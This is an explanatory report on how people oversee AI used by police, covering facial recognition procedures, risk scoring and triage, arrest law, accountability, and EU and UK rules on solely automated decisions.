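# Human oversight of police AI: decision support and supervision across the system lifecycle

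## Police AI tools and the people who act on them

Police forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate risk, match faces, handle emergency calls, search video and draft documents. Most of these tools learn patterns from data and return a probability or a best guess, so some of their outputs will be wrong even when the software works as intended. Human oversight means the arrangements by which people keep control of such tools. Forces tend to promise two forms of it. In decision support, an officer uses the AI output as one input to a decision that the officer makes and answers for. In lifecycle oversight, people control the system at every stage, from design and purchase through testing, use and monitoring to withdrawal.

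### Four kinds of output

A risk score estimates how likely something is to happen. For example, West Yorkshire Police use a tool called Corvus IOM Case, which scores each person's likelihood of reoffending, according to *England and Wales*, a news article from the civil liberties organisation Statewatch.

Face matching measures how alike two images of faces are. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, use it in three ways. Live facial recognition compares people walking past a camera with a list of wanted people. Retrospective recognition compares an unknown face from a source such as CCTV or a witness's phone with photographs of people held in custody. Operator-initiated recognition, which the force is trialling with a small number of trained users, lets an officer check the identity of a particular person.

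An alert draws an officer's attention to a person or case. Lincolnshire Police's CESIUM, which Statewatch also describes, uses the force's own records to flag children at risk of exploitation. A system usually reports a match or flags a case when a score exceeds an alert threshold, so whoever sets the threshold decides in advance which cases an officer will see.

Police can draft text with generative AI, which produces text or images on request. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) identifies 15 policing tasks that language models could take on, including summaries, witness statements and translation, and 17 associated risks. A draft normally has no score to show how far an officer should trust it, and it can reach a court as though a person had written it. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes a case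 in which an officer gave Microsoft Copilot the transcript of a victim's interview and asked it to write a personal statement that would bring the highest sentence.

### One face match, from camera to officer

Several people handle a single facial recognition match. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, the High Court judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) described the Metropolitan Police's procedure for live facial recognition when they ruled on whether the force's policy was lawful.

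Before any camera is running, an officer who wants a deployment applies in writing and attaches assessments of its effects on the community, equality and data protection. An authorising officer then decides whether the purpose, place and watchlist (the list of people the police are looking for) fit the policy, and whether the deployment is proportionate. For a crime hotspot, the authorising officer also approves the main types of offence that the watchlist will draw on.

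On the day, the software turns each passing face into a set of numbers, called a biometric template, and scores its similarity to the templates on the watchlist. If the score reaches the threshold, the software raises an alert. Otherwise, it immediately deletes the template and blurs the face on the police screens.

An operator watches the footage in real time, makes sure that the system is working and supports the officers on the street. A specially trained engagement officer compares the two images and decides whether the match is viable, allowing for anything about the person, the system or the surroundings that could have produced a false match. The engagement officer then decides whether to approach the person. Under the policy, an alert must not lead automatically to an approach, yet "the general expectation" is that officers will engage with the person. An alert alone should not count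 as sufficient grounds for arrest, search or detention, and officers should normally make further enquiries first.

Three levels of command sit above these officers. A Gold commander is responsible for strategy and must ensure that the deployment remains necessary and proportionate. A Silver commander runs the deployment on the ground and may suspend or end it at any time. Bronze commanders have operational duties under the Silver commander.

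The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) describes a police stop on a Monday in Victoria, central London. A facial recognition system alerted an officer in the control van, and colleagues stopped a man, questioned him briefly and let him go. The police later explained that the alert concerned court-imposed restrictions, not an arrest warrant.

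Shaun Thompson, one of the claimants in the High Court case, had a worse experience under an earlier version of the policy. On 23 February 2024 he passed the cameras near London Bridge, and the software matched him with his brother, for whom a court had issued a warrant. Officers doubted the match but still questioned him, made him prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. They ended the encounter after checking the brother's details on the Police National Computer, and a photograph of Thompson's passport on his phone confirmed who he was. The software had measured a real likeness between the brothers, but the officers chose how to respond to the alert.

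Errors of this sort are rare as a share of faces scanned but more common as a share of alerts. Between 1 January and 10 September 2024, the Metropolitan Police recorded one false alert for every 33,435 faces, and 2.1% of all alerts were false, which implies about one alert, true or false, for every 700 faces. The force kept its threshold at 0.6 from January 2020 to June 2024, then raised it to 0.62 and, on 25 July 2024, to 0.64. A higher threshold lowers the risk of a false alert. From January to 10 October 2025, the force counted 12 false alerts, and in four of those the police did not engage with the person.

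### How many tools there are

PROBabLE Futures, a four-year research project led by Northumbria University, compiled the first list of AI tools in use across policing and the courts in England and Wales. It published its findings in June 2026, together with a report by Lawal, Kotsoglou and colleagues (2026), *The Use of Probabilistic AI in Law Enforcement*. Northumbria University's *AI in policing* (2026) gives the total as 70 tools, with 27 live and around 34 at the trial or pilot stage. Statewatch gives the same total and the same number of live tools, but it counts 27 in trials and more than a dozen others in experiments or in uses that the researchers could not establish. The two accounts probably classify the early projects differently.

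The researchers also classify each tool by what it does with information, using definitions from the project's interim report, Taka, Sevegnani and colleagues (2025), *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales*. Analysis tools, such as face matching, classify, match or transcribe what they receive. Synthesis tools, such as those that score the risk of reoffending, combine data to predict or profile. Generation tools create new content from an instruction. According to Statewatch's account of the June 2026 mapping, 41 tools can do analysis, 19 synthesis and 28 generation. These add up to more than 70 because one tool can have several capabilities.

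In the interim report, Taka and colleagues found 58 tools, of which 33% (about 19) did synthesis and 26% (about 15) did generation. Since then, the number of synthesis tools on the map has stayed the same, while the number of generation tools has nearly doubled. Some of that increase may come from better searching by the researchers rather than new activity by the police. The map is also incomplete, because many forces did not take part in the interviews and the project otherwise depends on what organisations choose to publish.

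Most of the tools are used early in a case. In the interim count, 44 of the 58 had a use in community policing and the management of offenders, 37 in intelligence and 43 in investigation. Two had a use in charging decisions, one at trial and none in sentencing. Taka and colleagues suggest that this may reflect greater caution closer to the formal decisions. Officers therefore often see an AI output well before any prosecutor, defence lawyer or judge sees the case.

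### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of oversight often focus on a person's position relative to "the loop", the sequence from a system's output to an action in the world. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each output before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can approve or stop the individual action.

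These labels fit particular steps better than whole systems. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, separate prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and a person may be present at one step and absent from another. Live facial recognition in London contains all three arrangements. The engagement officer is in the loop because an alert leads to an approach to a member of the public only after an officer has judged it. The operator and the Silver commander are on the loop because they watch while the software scans faces by itself, and the commander can halt it. Nobody is in or on the loop when the software discards a face that scores below the threshold. If a wanted person scores 0.63 against a threshold of 0.64, no officer learns that they walked past.

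Leaving people out of a process can be a safeguard. In an earlier case against South Wales Police, the Court of Appeal regarded it as "crucial" that the system deleted unmatched data almost instantly, before anyone could look at it. Human review also guarantees little by itself. The PROBabLE Futures researchers found that it often exists in name only.

### Who holds power at each stage

An officer who judges an alert uses a tool that other people designed, bought and tested, and still others may examine the results afterwards. The table lists the stages of a system's life and the people with the most power over each.

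| Stage | Who holds power | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Supplier | Choose the algorithm, the training data and what the user sees |
| Purchase | Chief officer | Decide whether to buy, and on what terms |
| Testing | Chief officer, with advice from an ethics committee | Decide whether the results justify use |
| Use | Operator, engagement officer and commanders | Judge outputs, act on them or stop the system |
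| Monitoring | The force itself, and an inspector or other outside watchdog | Examine records, investigate conduct and report |
| Withdrawal | Chief officer or court | End the use, or rule it unlawful |

Suppliers matter because forces build relatively little of this software themselves. Northumbria University reports that 52% of the mapped tools come from commercial vendors. The Metropolitan Police's *Self assessment tool* records that the force uses an algorithm from NEC, a Japanese technology company, for live facial recognition.

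Chief officers have unusually wide power in England and Wales, where 43 forces share territorial policing. Chief constables keep operational independence over what they buy, as The Justice Gap's *Charity urges reform to curb police 'AI wild west'* (2026) explains. National bodies have issued much guidance, but *Fragmented Futures*, another PROBabLE Futures paper, links the forces' autonomy to uneven standards of oversight. William Webster, who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, has said his office found "no evidence" of forces following the national model for decisions about new technology, as Statewatch reports.

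An ethics committee brings in people from outside the chain of command. In November 2026, Elworthy (2026) reported in *New Cambridgeshire panel to scrutinise police use of AI* that independent experts would examine the local force's use of AI. As long as the chief constable keeps the final decision, such a panel has to work mainly through advice and publicity.

Outside watchdogs have firmer powers, though they often use them after the event. The Independent Office for Police Conduct, which investigates serious complaints against the police, is looking into a senior Derbyshire detective for allegedly using Copilot to make decisions in criminal cases, according to TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026). Forces can also stop using AI for a task without a court order. In June 2026, forces in England and Wales paused its use in court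 statements because of concerns about accuracy, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (2026).

Courts can do more than any of these bodies, but only on the questions the parties bring to them. In the South Wales case, the Court of Appeal found the force's rules unlawful because they left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. Thompson and his fellow claimant made a similar argument against the London policy in 2026 and lost. The judges, Holgate and Farbey, stressed that they were deciding whether the policy was lawful, not the merits of facial recognition.

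### Who decides the case, and who controls the system

Victoria Police, the police force of the Australian state of Victoria, lists human oversight as one of eight principles in its AI ethics framework, dated 20 March 2024 (Victoria Police, 2024). Under that heading, *Enabling principles* limits AI to uses that "inform and enhance decision making" and rules out AI making decisions independently. It also calls for people to keep suitable oversight and control of the technology throughout development, deployment and operation. Elsewhere, the document states that AI alone should never exercise police powers and that human discretion should come first for reasons of fairness and accountability.

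The two commitments concern different decisions, though they appear together and are easy to confuse. Decision support concerns who decides, in a particular case, whether a man is the one on the watchlist and whether to stop him. Lifecycle oversight concerns who controls the system, including who chose the algorithm, set the threshold and put the cameras near London Bridge, and who can remove them.

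A police force can keep its promise that officers decide each case and still break its promise to supervise the system across its lifecycle, or the reverse. Its officers may examine every alert with care, for example, even though nobody has tested the software on the people who live in their district. Another force may test, audit and document its software thoroughly, but if its officers stop everyone the software flags without looking at the images, the software in practice decides whom they stop.

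## The rule that AI may inform police decisions but not make them

Police organisations in Britain, Australia and New Zealand have adopted much the same rule, which lets AI inform a decision but requires a person to make it. Some of their wordings cover more than others. The reasons for the rule also support different versions of it, which becomes clear when a tool does something less visible than recommending an arrest.

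### How police organisations word it

The Australia New Zealand Policing Advisory Agency wrote a version of this rule for the police commissioners of both countries. ANZPAA (2023) published it on 14 July 2023 as one of nine principles on a single page. Under this principle, forces should use AI only to inform decisions, "rather than to independently make decisions or determine outcomes" (reprinted in AiPOL 2025). AiPOL, an Australian policing journal, also published a primer by Janis Dalins and Campbell Wilson, whose research laboratory helped design the principles. They explain that each force can choose how to apply the principles.

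Victoria Police's *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework* (2024) draws on those principles. One risk it lists is that software could replace officers in exercising powers such as arrest and the use of force. Victoria Police's rule is that "no police powers or responsibilities should ever be exercised by an AI technology alone", and any process involving AI must have a human decision-maker. The Australian Federal Police's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency Statement* requires a person to review machine-produced material before anyone uses it in an operational decision.

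The chief officers of Britain's National Police Chiefs' Council all endorsed a set of principles on 28 September 2023. The council's *Covenant for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Policing* (2023) requires everyone who develops or uses AI in policing to give the principles "due regard", which in ordinary legal usage means taking them seriously but being able to depart from them for good reason. UKAuthority's *Police adviser publishes principles for use of AI* summarises the Covenant as requiring AI to be lawful, transparent, explainable, responsible, accountable and robust. Chief constables and elected police and crime commissioners, with help from their ethics committees, must ensure that forces uphold the Covenant.

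The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, has since incorporated the Covenant into its national guidance. Its *Data ethics principles* (2025) call it "essential" that a human makes the final decision wherever there is a risk of affecting an individual, a group or a community. *Deciding when to use AI* (2025) adds that the person deciding should be aware of the AI's risks and limitations.

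The College's wording covers only the final decision, so a force could comply with it while software took several of the steps that led there. The Australian and New Zealand principle also covers outcomes, however they come about. Victoria's wording is the broadest, requiring a human decision-maker for every process involving AI. This is hard to take literally, because it would include the automatic transcription of an interview, where it is not obvious what the person would be deciding.

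### The officer's own suspicion

One argument for the rule comes from the law of arrest:

1. The law gives the power of arrest to a constable who has reasonable grounds to suspect someone.
2. Those grounds must be in the constable's own mind at the time of the arrest.
3. An order to arrest, with no further information, does not supply them.
4. A bare AI output is like an order of that kind.
5. So a constable cannot lawfully arrest someone on a bare AI output.

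The authority for the first three steps is *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (1996), decided by the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court. A constable in Northern Ireland had arrested O'Hara in connection with a murder after a superior officer briefed the constable and ordered the arrest. The judges unanimously rejected the police lawyers' argument that the order was enough by itself to justify the arrest. Lord Steyn asked how "the badge of the superior officer" could "make a difference". O'Hara still lost, because the trial judge had been entitled to infer that the briefing contained more than the order.

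In *Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis v Raissi* (2008), the Court of Appeal agreed with the trial judge that an officer cannot justify an arrest by saying that a superior probably had other information. A detective constable had arrested Mohamed Raissi on suspicion of terrorism ten days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the police held Raissi for four and a half days. The trial judge found that the constable had lacked reasonable grounds. An officer who assumes that there must be a good basis for a software output is in the same position, and his position is weaker if nobody can tell him what that basis was.

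The argument is weak where it compares an output to an order. A facial recognition alert normally carries some information, such as whom the person resembles and why the police want them. In *Hough v Chief Constable of Staffordshire Police* (2001), the Court of Appeal considered a warning on the police computer. According to the Law Gazette's *Tort* (2001), a patrol stopped a car because of a damaged windscreen, and a routine check showed that the occupant might have a firearm. The patrol called a rapid response team. Officers arrested a passenger, handcuffed him, searched him roughly and took him to a police station, but found no weapon.

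The trial judge awarded the passenger £10,000 because the police had not shown that whoever made the entry had reasonable grounds for it. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision. The judges held that an arresting officer can never be a "mere conduit" for someone else, but that an entry on the police computer is likely to justify suspicion, and the police need not prove the grounds for the entry. The suspicion must be the officer's own, but *Hough* suggests that it can be lawful even if the officer has not checked whether the computer was right. A future court might treat a statistical score differently from an entry that a colleague typed.

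The argument also applies only to powers that depend on an officer's suspicion, such as arrest. Police do not need reasonable grounds to rank calls, assign a detective or close a file, and much of the AI on the PROBabLE Futures map is used at that early stage.

### Someone to answer for it

Accountability is a broader reason for the rule. An arrest or a refusal to investigate can do serious harm, so somebody must be open to questioning and punishment for the decision. A court can convict a constable or order damages, and a chief constable can dismiss an officer. Nobody can do any of this to software, so a person must make the decision.

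AiPOL take this view in the journal's foreword. They consider the independent office of constable, which makes each officer personally answerable in law, to be Australians' main protection against AI overreach, ahead of legislation. The Australian Federal Police likewise promise that responsibility "will always remain with an individual AFP appointee".

A person can be held responsible for what an automated system did despite having had little control over it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, found this pattern by studying well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage that followed. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation "at the expense of the nearest human operator". Memex's *Moral crumple zones*, a newspaper column about the idea, gives as examples the operators at the Three Mile Island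 nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France aircraft, and the safety driver in an Uber test car. Elish is therefore wary of the assurance that a human in the loop can always overrule the machine.

A case from Texas shows how several people can approve an arrest without knowing what they are relying on. The details are allegations from a lawsuit, as reported in the press. Police in the Houston area arrested Harvey Eugene Murphy Jr in October 2023 for an armed robbery at a sunglasses shop. Staff at the shop and at Macy's, a department store chain, had shared security footage and given the police his name. Murphy said he was living in California at the time of the robbery. He spent several weeks in jail, where he says other prisoners beat and raped him, before the authorities confirmed his alibi and dropped the charges. He argues that only facial recognition software could have connected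 him with the footage, though nobody had confirmed this by January 2024.

In their primer, Dalins and Wilson ask whether the judicial officer who issued the warrant in this case and the officer who carried it out knew that software might have produced the identification, and whether knowing this would have changed what they did. If so, they ask, "was there really a human in the loop?" Each could be held accountable for a signature but may not have been able to question the match.

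Despite this objection, the accountability argument still shows that somebody must answer, but not that it should be the last officer to touch the case. Responsibility should go with control, and much of the control lies higher up. The College of Policing already holds chief constables accountable for the technology they buy and authorise, including its safety. An officer should answer for ignoring an obvious mismatch between two photographs, while the chief constable should answer for a badly set threshold or untested software.

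### What officers notice, and what they add

Another argument for the rule is that it should lead to better decisions. A sound decision often depends on details that no database holds, such as a witness's manner or a plausible explanation for being in the wrong place. Software has only the data that people have given it, so an officer who can notice these details and also uses the software should decide better than the software would alone.

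Shaun Thompson's stop near London Bridge gives this some support, since officers cleared him with information that the face match had not used. But they also threatened to arrest him when they already doubted the match.

Officers also bring inconsistency and prejudice. Surrey Police and Sussex Police's *Artificial Intelligence Policy (Surrey and Sussex)* (2026) warns staff that data on arrests and on stop and search contain bias "because a human has been able to apply discretion". Discretion lets an officer respond to unusual circumstances, but it also lets two officers treat similar people differently. The policy still requires human challenge in every use of AI, partly to prevent discrimination. An officer can catch a machine's mistake in one case even if officers as a group produce a biased pattern over thousands, so someone has to check the officers too. The Australian and New Zealand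 principle calls for oversight of "decisions involving human discretion" as well as oversight of the AI.

Unlike the argument from accountability, this argument depends on whether an officer with a tool does better than the tool alone. Researchers can measure this, and the answer may vary from task to task. If the software did better alone at some task, concern for quality would be a reason to remove the officer from that task.

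### Judgement by a person

Some people would object to a machine's decision even if it were more accurate than a person's. They argue that stopping someone, or telling a victim that nobody will investigate, means judging that person's situation, and that respect requires whoever does this to consider the person as an individual and listen to what he or she says. Software compares people with patterns in data about other people, so they conclude that anyone affected by a police decision is owed the judgement of another person. The Australian Federal Police express something close to this view when they call policing "a human and societal contract that will always require human judgement and interaction".

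The claim about software was easier to make when police tools only produced scores. A language model can take in an explanation and reply to it, so anyone who still holds the view has to argue that a reply is not enough, perhaps because only someone who understands what it is like to be stopped or disbelieved can show respect. That may be right, but it is a claim about minds and morals that no police document defends.

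A practical objection is that someone who has spent weeks in jail because of a wrong identification may care far more about accuracy than about who made the mistake. An officer who approves an alert after a two-second glance also shows the person little respect. People may instead be owed the chance to put their case to a human who can change the result, and a good appeal could provide that even if a machine decided first. Dalins and Wilson note that automation does not remove anyone's right of appeal. But an appeal cannot give back time spent in a cell, so human judgement has to come before an arrest, though it can come after a small fine.

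### Why speed cameras seem acceptable

The speed camera, a machine most people already live with, does far more than inform police decisions. Dalins and Wilson advise forces to apply the principles to any policing task that they automate, whether or not anyone calls it AI, and on that reading the principles cover speed cameras. A camera in England or Wales measures a car's speed and photographs it. The keeper of the vehicle receives a notice and must say who was driving, and the driver can then usually accept a fixed penalty or contest the case in court. Even if a member of staff checks the photograph before the notice goes out, they are confirming the number plate, not considering whether the driver deserves a penalty. For drivers who pay, the camera has effectively determined the outcome.

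Few people regard this as a machine exercising police powers, mainly because a public authority has already made the judgement about how fast is too fast on that road, and the machine only measures speed. Parliament even trusts the instrument more than a human observer, since under the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984 a court cannot convict a driver of speeding on one witness's opinion of the speed alone. The driver can also read the limit on a sign beforehand and dispute the measurement afterwards.

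A risk score has none of these features. It predicts something that has not happened, so the person cannot show that it is false, and there is no posted limit to stay under. The speed camera therefore justifies only a narrow exception, where people have already made the judgement in a public rule and a machine establishes one checkable fact. Even then, a person has to be available to hear drivers who had a good reason to speed, such as rushing to a hospital.

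### Alerts that officers cannot ignore

In *Hough*, people made every formal decision. The patrol chose to call for help and an officer chose to make the arrest, so the case would comply with Victoria Police's ban on AI exercising powers alone. Yet few officers would approach a car casually after reading that its occupant might have a gun. Ignoring the warning could lead to a death, and the officers had little time to find out who had written it or why.

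A system is supporting a decision rather than making it if the same people would often reach the same result with a different output. Without the firearm warning, the stop would probably have ended in a conversation about a windscreen. If the result nearly always changes with the output, the system is making the decision, regardless of who signs the form. By this measure, live facial recognition in London leaves officers some discretion, since they did not engage with the person in a third of the false alerts counted in 2025. The figures do not show whether officers recognised those alerts as false or lost sight of the person in a crowd.

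A camera system that reported what looked like a gun would put officers under the same pressure as the entry in *Hough*. They would still have discretion, but whoever set the confidence level required for an alert would make most of the real choice. Accountability could also fail in a way that Elish's account does not describe. In *Hough* the arresting officer had acted reasonably and the police did not have to justify the entry, so no one was blamed, and a passenger who had no weapon received no compensation for the arrest.

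### The report nobody opens

Suppose a police force receives 1,000 crime reports in a week and has enough staff to read 300. Software scores the reports and lists the most urgent first. Staff read the first 300 carefully and make every decision about them, but nobody opens the other 700. A burglary ranked 640th is not investigated, even though neither the staff nor the software decided against investigating it.

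The force could claim to have kept the College of Policing's rule, because there was no final decision for the technology to make. That claim would be harder to make under the Australian and New Zealand wording, because the ranking determined the outcome. The law in *O'Hara* does not help the victim, because police do not need grounds for suspicion to leave a report unread.

The software causes only part of this problem. A force with too few staff will leave some reports unread under any system, and reading them in order of arrival has few advantages. The software only determines which reports go unread, but it applies the same criteria every week. If it ranks short reports or reports in poor English too low, those victims will keep ending up near the bottom, and the staff who might have noticed the pattern will never see the evidence for it.

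Forces already use AI for this kind of sorting. A UK government factsheet, *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), supports using AI to triage calls to 101, the non-emergency police number, so that calls which are not for the police go to the right agency. The government does not currently support using AI to answer 999 emergency calls. The College of Policing suggests call routing as a starting point for forces with little experience of AI, because it is less directly related to the front line. That seems too relaxed, because if the software mistakes a report of harassment for a noise complaint, the police may never hear of the crime. The caller will at least learn of the mistake and can ring back, whereas someone whose report is far down the queue may hear nothing. Surrey Police and Sussex Police are more alert to the issue. They tell staff to treat a tool as likely AI if it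 helps to prioritise investigations, which brings it under their requirement for human challenge.

A tool that predicts which crimes the police can solve raises the problem in another form, because an officer may well see the score. If a case scores 5% and the officer can still keep it open, the score is decision support. If the force tells staff to close everything below 20%, whoever chose that cutoff has in effect closed thousands of cases without reading them. The cutoff also reflects an unstated judgment about how much effort a crime deserves, which no estimate of the odds can settle. A rape may be hard to solve and still deserve months of work.

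Such a tool could also make its own predictions come true. The police are unlikely to solve a case once they close it, so a low score will usually look correct afterwards. AiPOL reprints a related example from Los Angeles, where the police dropped PredPol, a program that predicted where crime would occur. Critics argued that it created a feedback loop in which areas with more police had more arrests, which then appeared in the data as more crime. In a similar loop with solvability scores, the police would do less work on a type of crime, solve fewer cases, and later have figures that made it look harder to solve.

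Careful decisions about the 300 top-ranked reports do not help the victim whose report is ranked 640th. That person depends on control over the system itself. Someone with authority has to choose the cut-off and answer for it, and staff have to read some of the reports below it to find out what the software misses.

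## When a human's part in a decision counts in law

Police principles require a person to decide, but they give little detail about how much that person has to do. Data protection law has to be more exact because it restricts solely automated decisions, meaning decisions about someone made without meaningful human involvement. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. The European Union adopted a general version in 1995 and now has one rule in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers most organisations, and another in a directive for the police.

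In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies and found that 20 restrict "solely" automated decisions. Such a rule stops applying once a person's involvement counts in law, so organisations have a reason to add a person who does very little. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) expect most AI systems to fall outside the GDPR's rule for this reason.

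The timing of human review also matters. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), distinguishes two legal roles for it. Review before a decision takes effect can stop the decision from being solely automated, while review afterwards is a remedy and the decision remains automated.

### Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive

The EU's rule for police is Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016). It requires member states to pass legislation prohibiting a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affects them, unless a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards. Member states may adopt stricter rules.

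The Directive does not define "solely". The EU's data protection authorities rejected a literal reading of the same word in the GDPR, and Rijo quotes their requirement that human involvement be "not a token review". A literal reading would let a police force escape the Directive's ban by having someone press a key. A decision is still solely automated if an officer approves every score without looking further.

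An adverse legal effect is a change for the worse in someone's rights, such as the loss of a firearms certificate. The phrase "significantly affects" is wider. Shaun Thompson lost no legal right when he was stopped near London Bridge, but the stop still seems to have significantly affected him. An alert that only appears on a control-room screen probably has neither effect.

The only exception is for decisions that EU or national law authorises. The GDPR also allows exceptions based on a contract or the person's explicit consent, but Article 11 does not. Consent means little when the police can compel cooperation, and the Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion on some key issues of the Law Enforcement Directive (EU 2016/680)* (2017) says consent alone can never justify police use of sensitive data. The authorising law must also contain safeguards, so a general power to prevent crime would be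 a doubtful basis.

Those safeguards must include at least the right to obtain human intervention from the body responsible for the decision. The Directive's preamble, which guides interpretation, adds that people should be able to give their side, obtain an explanation and challenge the result. Article 11 does not guarantee that a person decides first, since a country can authorise an automated decision and provide these safeguards only afterwards.

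Sensitive data, including biometric data that identifies someone, needs further protective measures. Article 11 also bans profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of such data. That ban does not contain the word "solely", so it still applies when an officer takes part in the decision. In *The EU AI Act and Criminal Justice*, Solarczyk Krausová reads the Directive together with the AI Act, which has its own bans on decisions based solely on a match.

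### A credit score that counted as the decision

The leading ruling on solely automated decisions, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerns a loan. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided the case, which is usually called *SCHUFA* after a German company that sells scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a woman known as OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some of them. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but, citing trade secrecy, would not disclose the factors or their weights. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

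The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was already an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

The CJEU said that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* sets out the reasoning in three steps. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. The calculation was profiling, so it was clearly automated. And it significantly affected OQ, because a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

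Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes a passage in which the Court also worried about a gap in protection. If the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would not have to explain it, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. The bank would have to explain its decision, but it did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score, so nobody who owed OQ an explanation could give her one.

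The ruling also treats Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, as the law firm Bristows notes in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* The Court did not define "strongly". A refusal rate close to 100% was enough, but the Court gave no figure below which a score is merely one input.

### How far *SCHUFA* reaches the police

Article 11 and Article 22 describe a solely automated decision in nearly the same words, and the two laws define profiling identically. Both articles are meant to protect people from decisions that no human has considered. If a police force stopped almost everyone above a certain score, a court could reasonably hold that the score was the decision, even though an officer made each stop.

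The argument about the gap is weaker for police. SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, but a police force often both runs the software and acts on the result, so a complainant knows whom to ask. The gap reappears if one agency produces a risk score for another, or if a supplier keeps the software's workings secret.

The GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive also differ in what the person could find out. The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. According to Rijo, the CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that this means the procedure and principles actually applied, in a case about a woman who failed an automated credit check for a phone contract costing €10 a month. A company that claims a trade secret must put the claim to a court or regulator. The Directive's right of access does not list this kind of information,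 and countries may restrict access to protect an investigation. Calling a police score a "decision" would therefore bring it under Article 11 of the Directive but would not give the suspect the information OQ wanted.

So *SCHUFA* probably carries over to Article 11 on what counts as a decision, but less so on what the person is entitled to know. The Court does not yet appear to have applied it there. Regulators are enforcing the GDPR's rule against private companies. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports a penalty, which Uber has appealed, for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings. Some deactivations were temporary, which suggests that a police force could not avoid the issue by calling a measure provisional.

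### Passenger data and a review that has to matter

The CJEU's judgment of 21 June 2022 in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19) is closer to police work. EU law requires airlines to send passengers' booking data to a national unit, which automatically compares them with police databases and with preset criteria for spotting terrorists and serious criminals. A Belgian human rights association challenged the Belgian law implementing this scheme, and Belgium's Constitutional Court referred the case to the CJEU.

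The CJEU upheld the scheme but read it narrowly, partly because the software was so often wrong. In 2018 and 2019, human review found that the automated match was incorrect for at least five out of every six people identified. The passenger-data directive already required someone to review each hit individually by non-automated means, and the Court set out what that review must involve:

- Staff need clear rules and objective criteria for judging whether a hit really points to someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime.
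- They must check that the result is not discriminatory.
- The unit must keep records so that others can verify the review was lawful.
- If the reviewer and the software disagree, the authority that acts on the hit must give preference to the reviewer.

The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human involvement. It reasoned that it might be impossible to tell why such a program had produced a hit, which could leave the passenger unable to challenge it in court. In a statement that appears in Scoop's *In A Bittersweet Ruling, EU Court Of Justice Allows EU-wide Border Surveillance*, the digital rights group Access Now called instead for a complete ban on automated profiling of travellers from these data.

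The duty to review every hit comes from the passenger-data directive, and a police force using a different tool cannot assume that Article 11 imposes it too. But the Court interpreted that duty in light of fundamental rights that apply to all police work under EU law. Its interpretation is therefore the best available guide to what a European court would expect from an officer reviewing matches. *SCHUFA* is more useful for deciding which step needs the review.

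A ruling of 19 March 2026 supports a similar conclusion, though it does not concern Article 11. Mazzantini (2026) reports that police cannot take suspects' fingerprints and photographs automatically. Officers must examine whether this is necessary in each case. Heise's *ECJ ruling* adds that a court may punish a refusal only if the police request was lawful.

### The United Kingdom's rules since February 2026

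The United Kingdom used to follow the pattern of Article 11. *Law enforcement processing* (2018) barred the police from taking a significant decision by automated means alone unless a law required or authorised it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that rule with sections 50A to 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Police may now generally take such decisions if they provide safeguards.

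Under section 50A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the result. The section covers only decisions that have an adverse legal effect or a similarly significant adverse effect. Ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that specify whether particular kinds of involvement are meaningful. A future government could use this power to decide whether quick approvals count.

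A ban similar to the old one still applies to decisions based even partly on sensitive data, unless the person explicitly consents or a law requires or authorises the decision. Biometric identification data is sensitive, so the stricter rule covers an automated decision based on a face match. It usually doesn't cover one based on a reoffending score calculated from arrest records, although that score could affect someone's life for longer than a face match.

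For other automated decisions, the force must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. It can drop all four safeguards where necessary for one of several reasons, including to avoid harming an investigation, public security or national security. If it does, it must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

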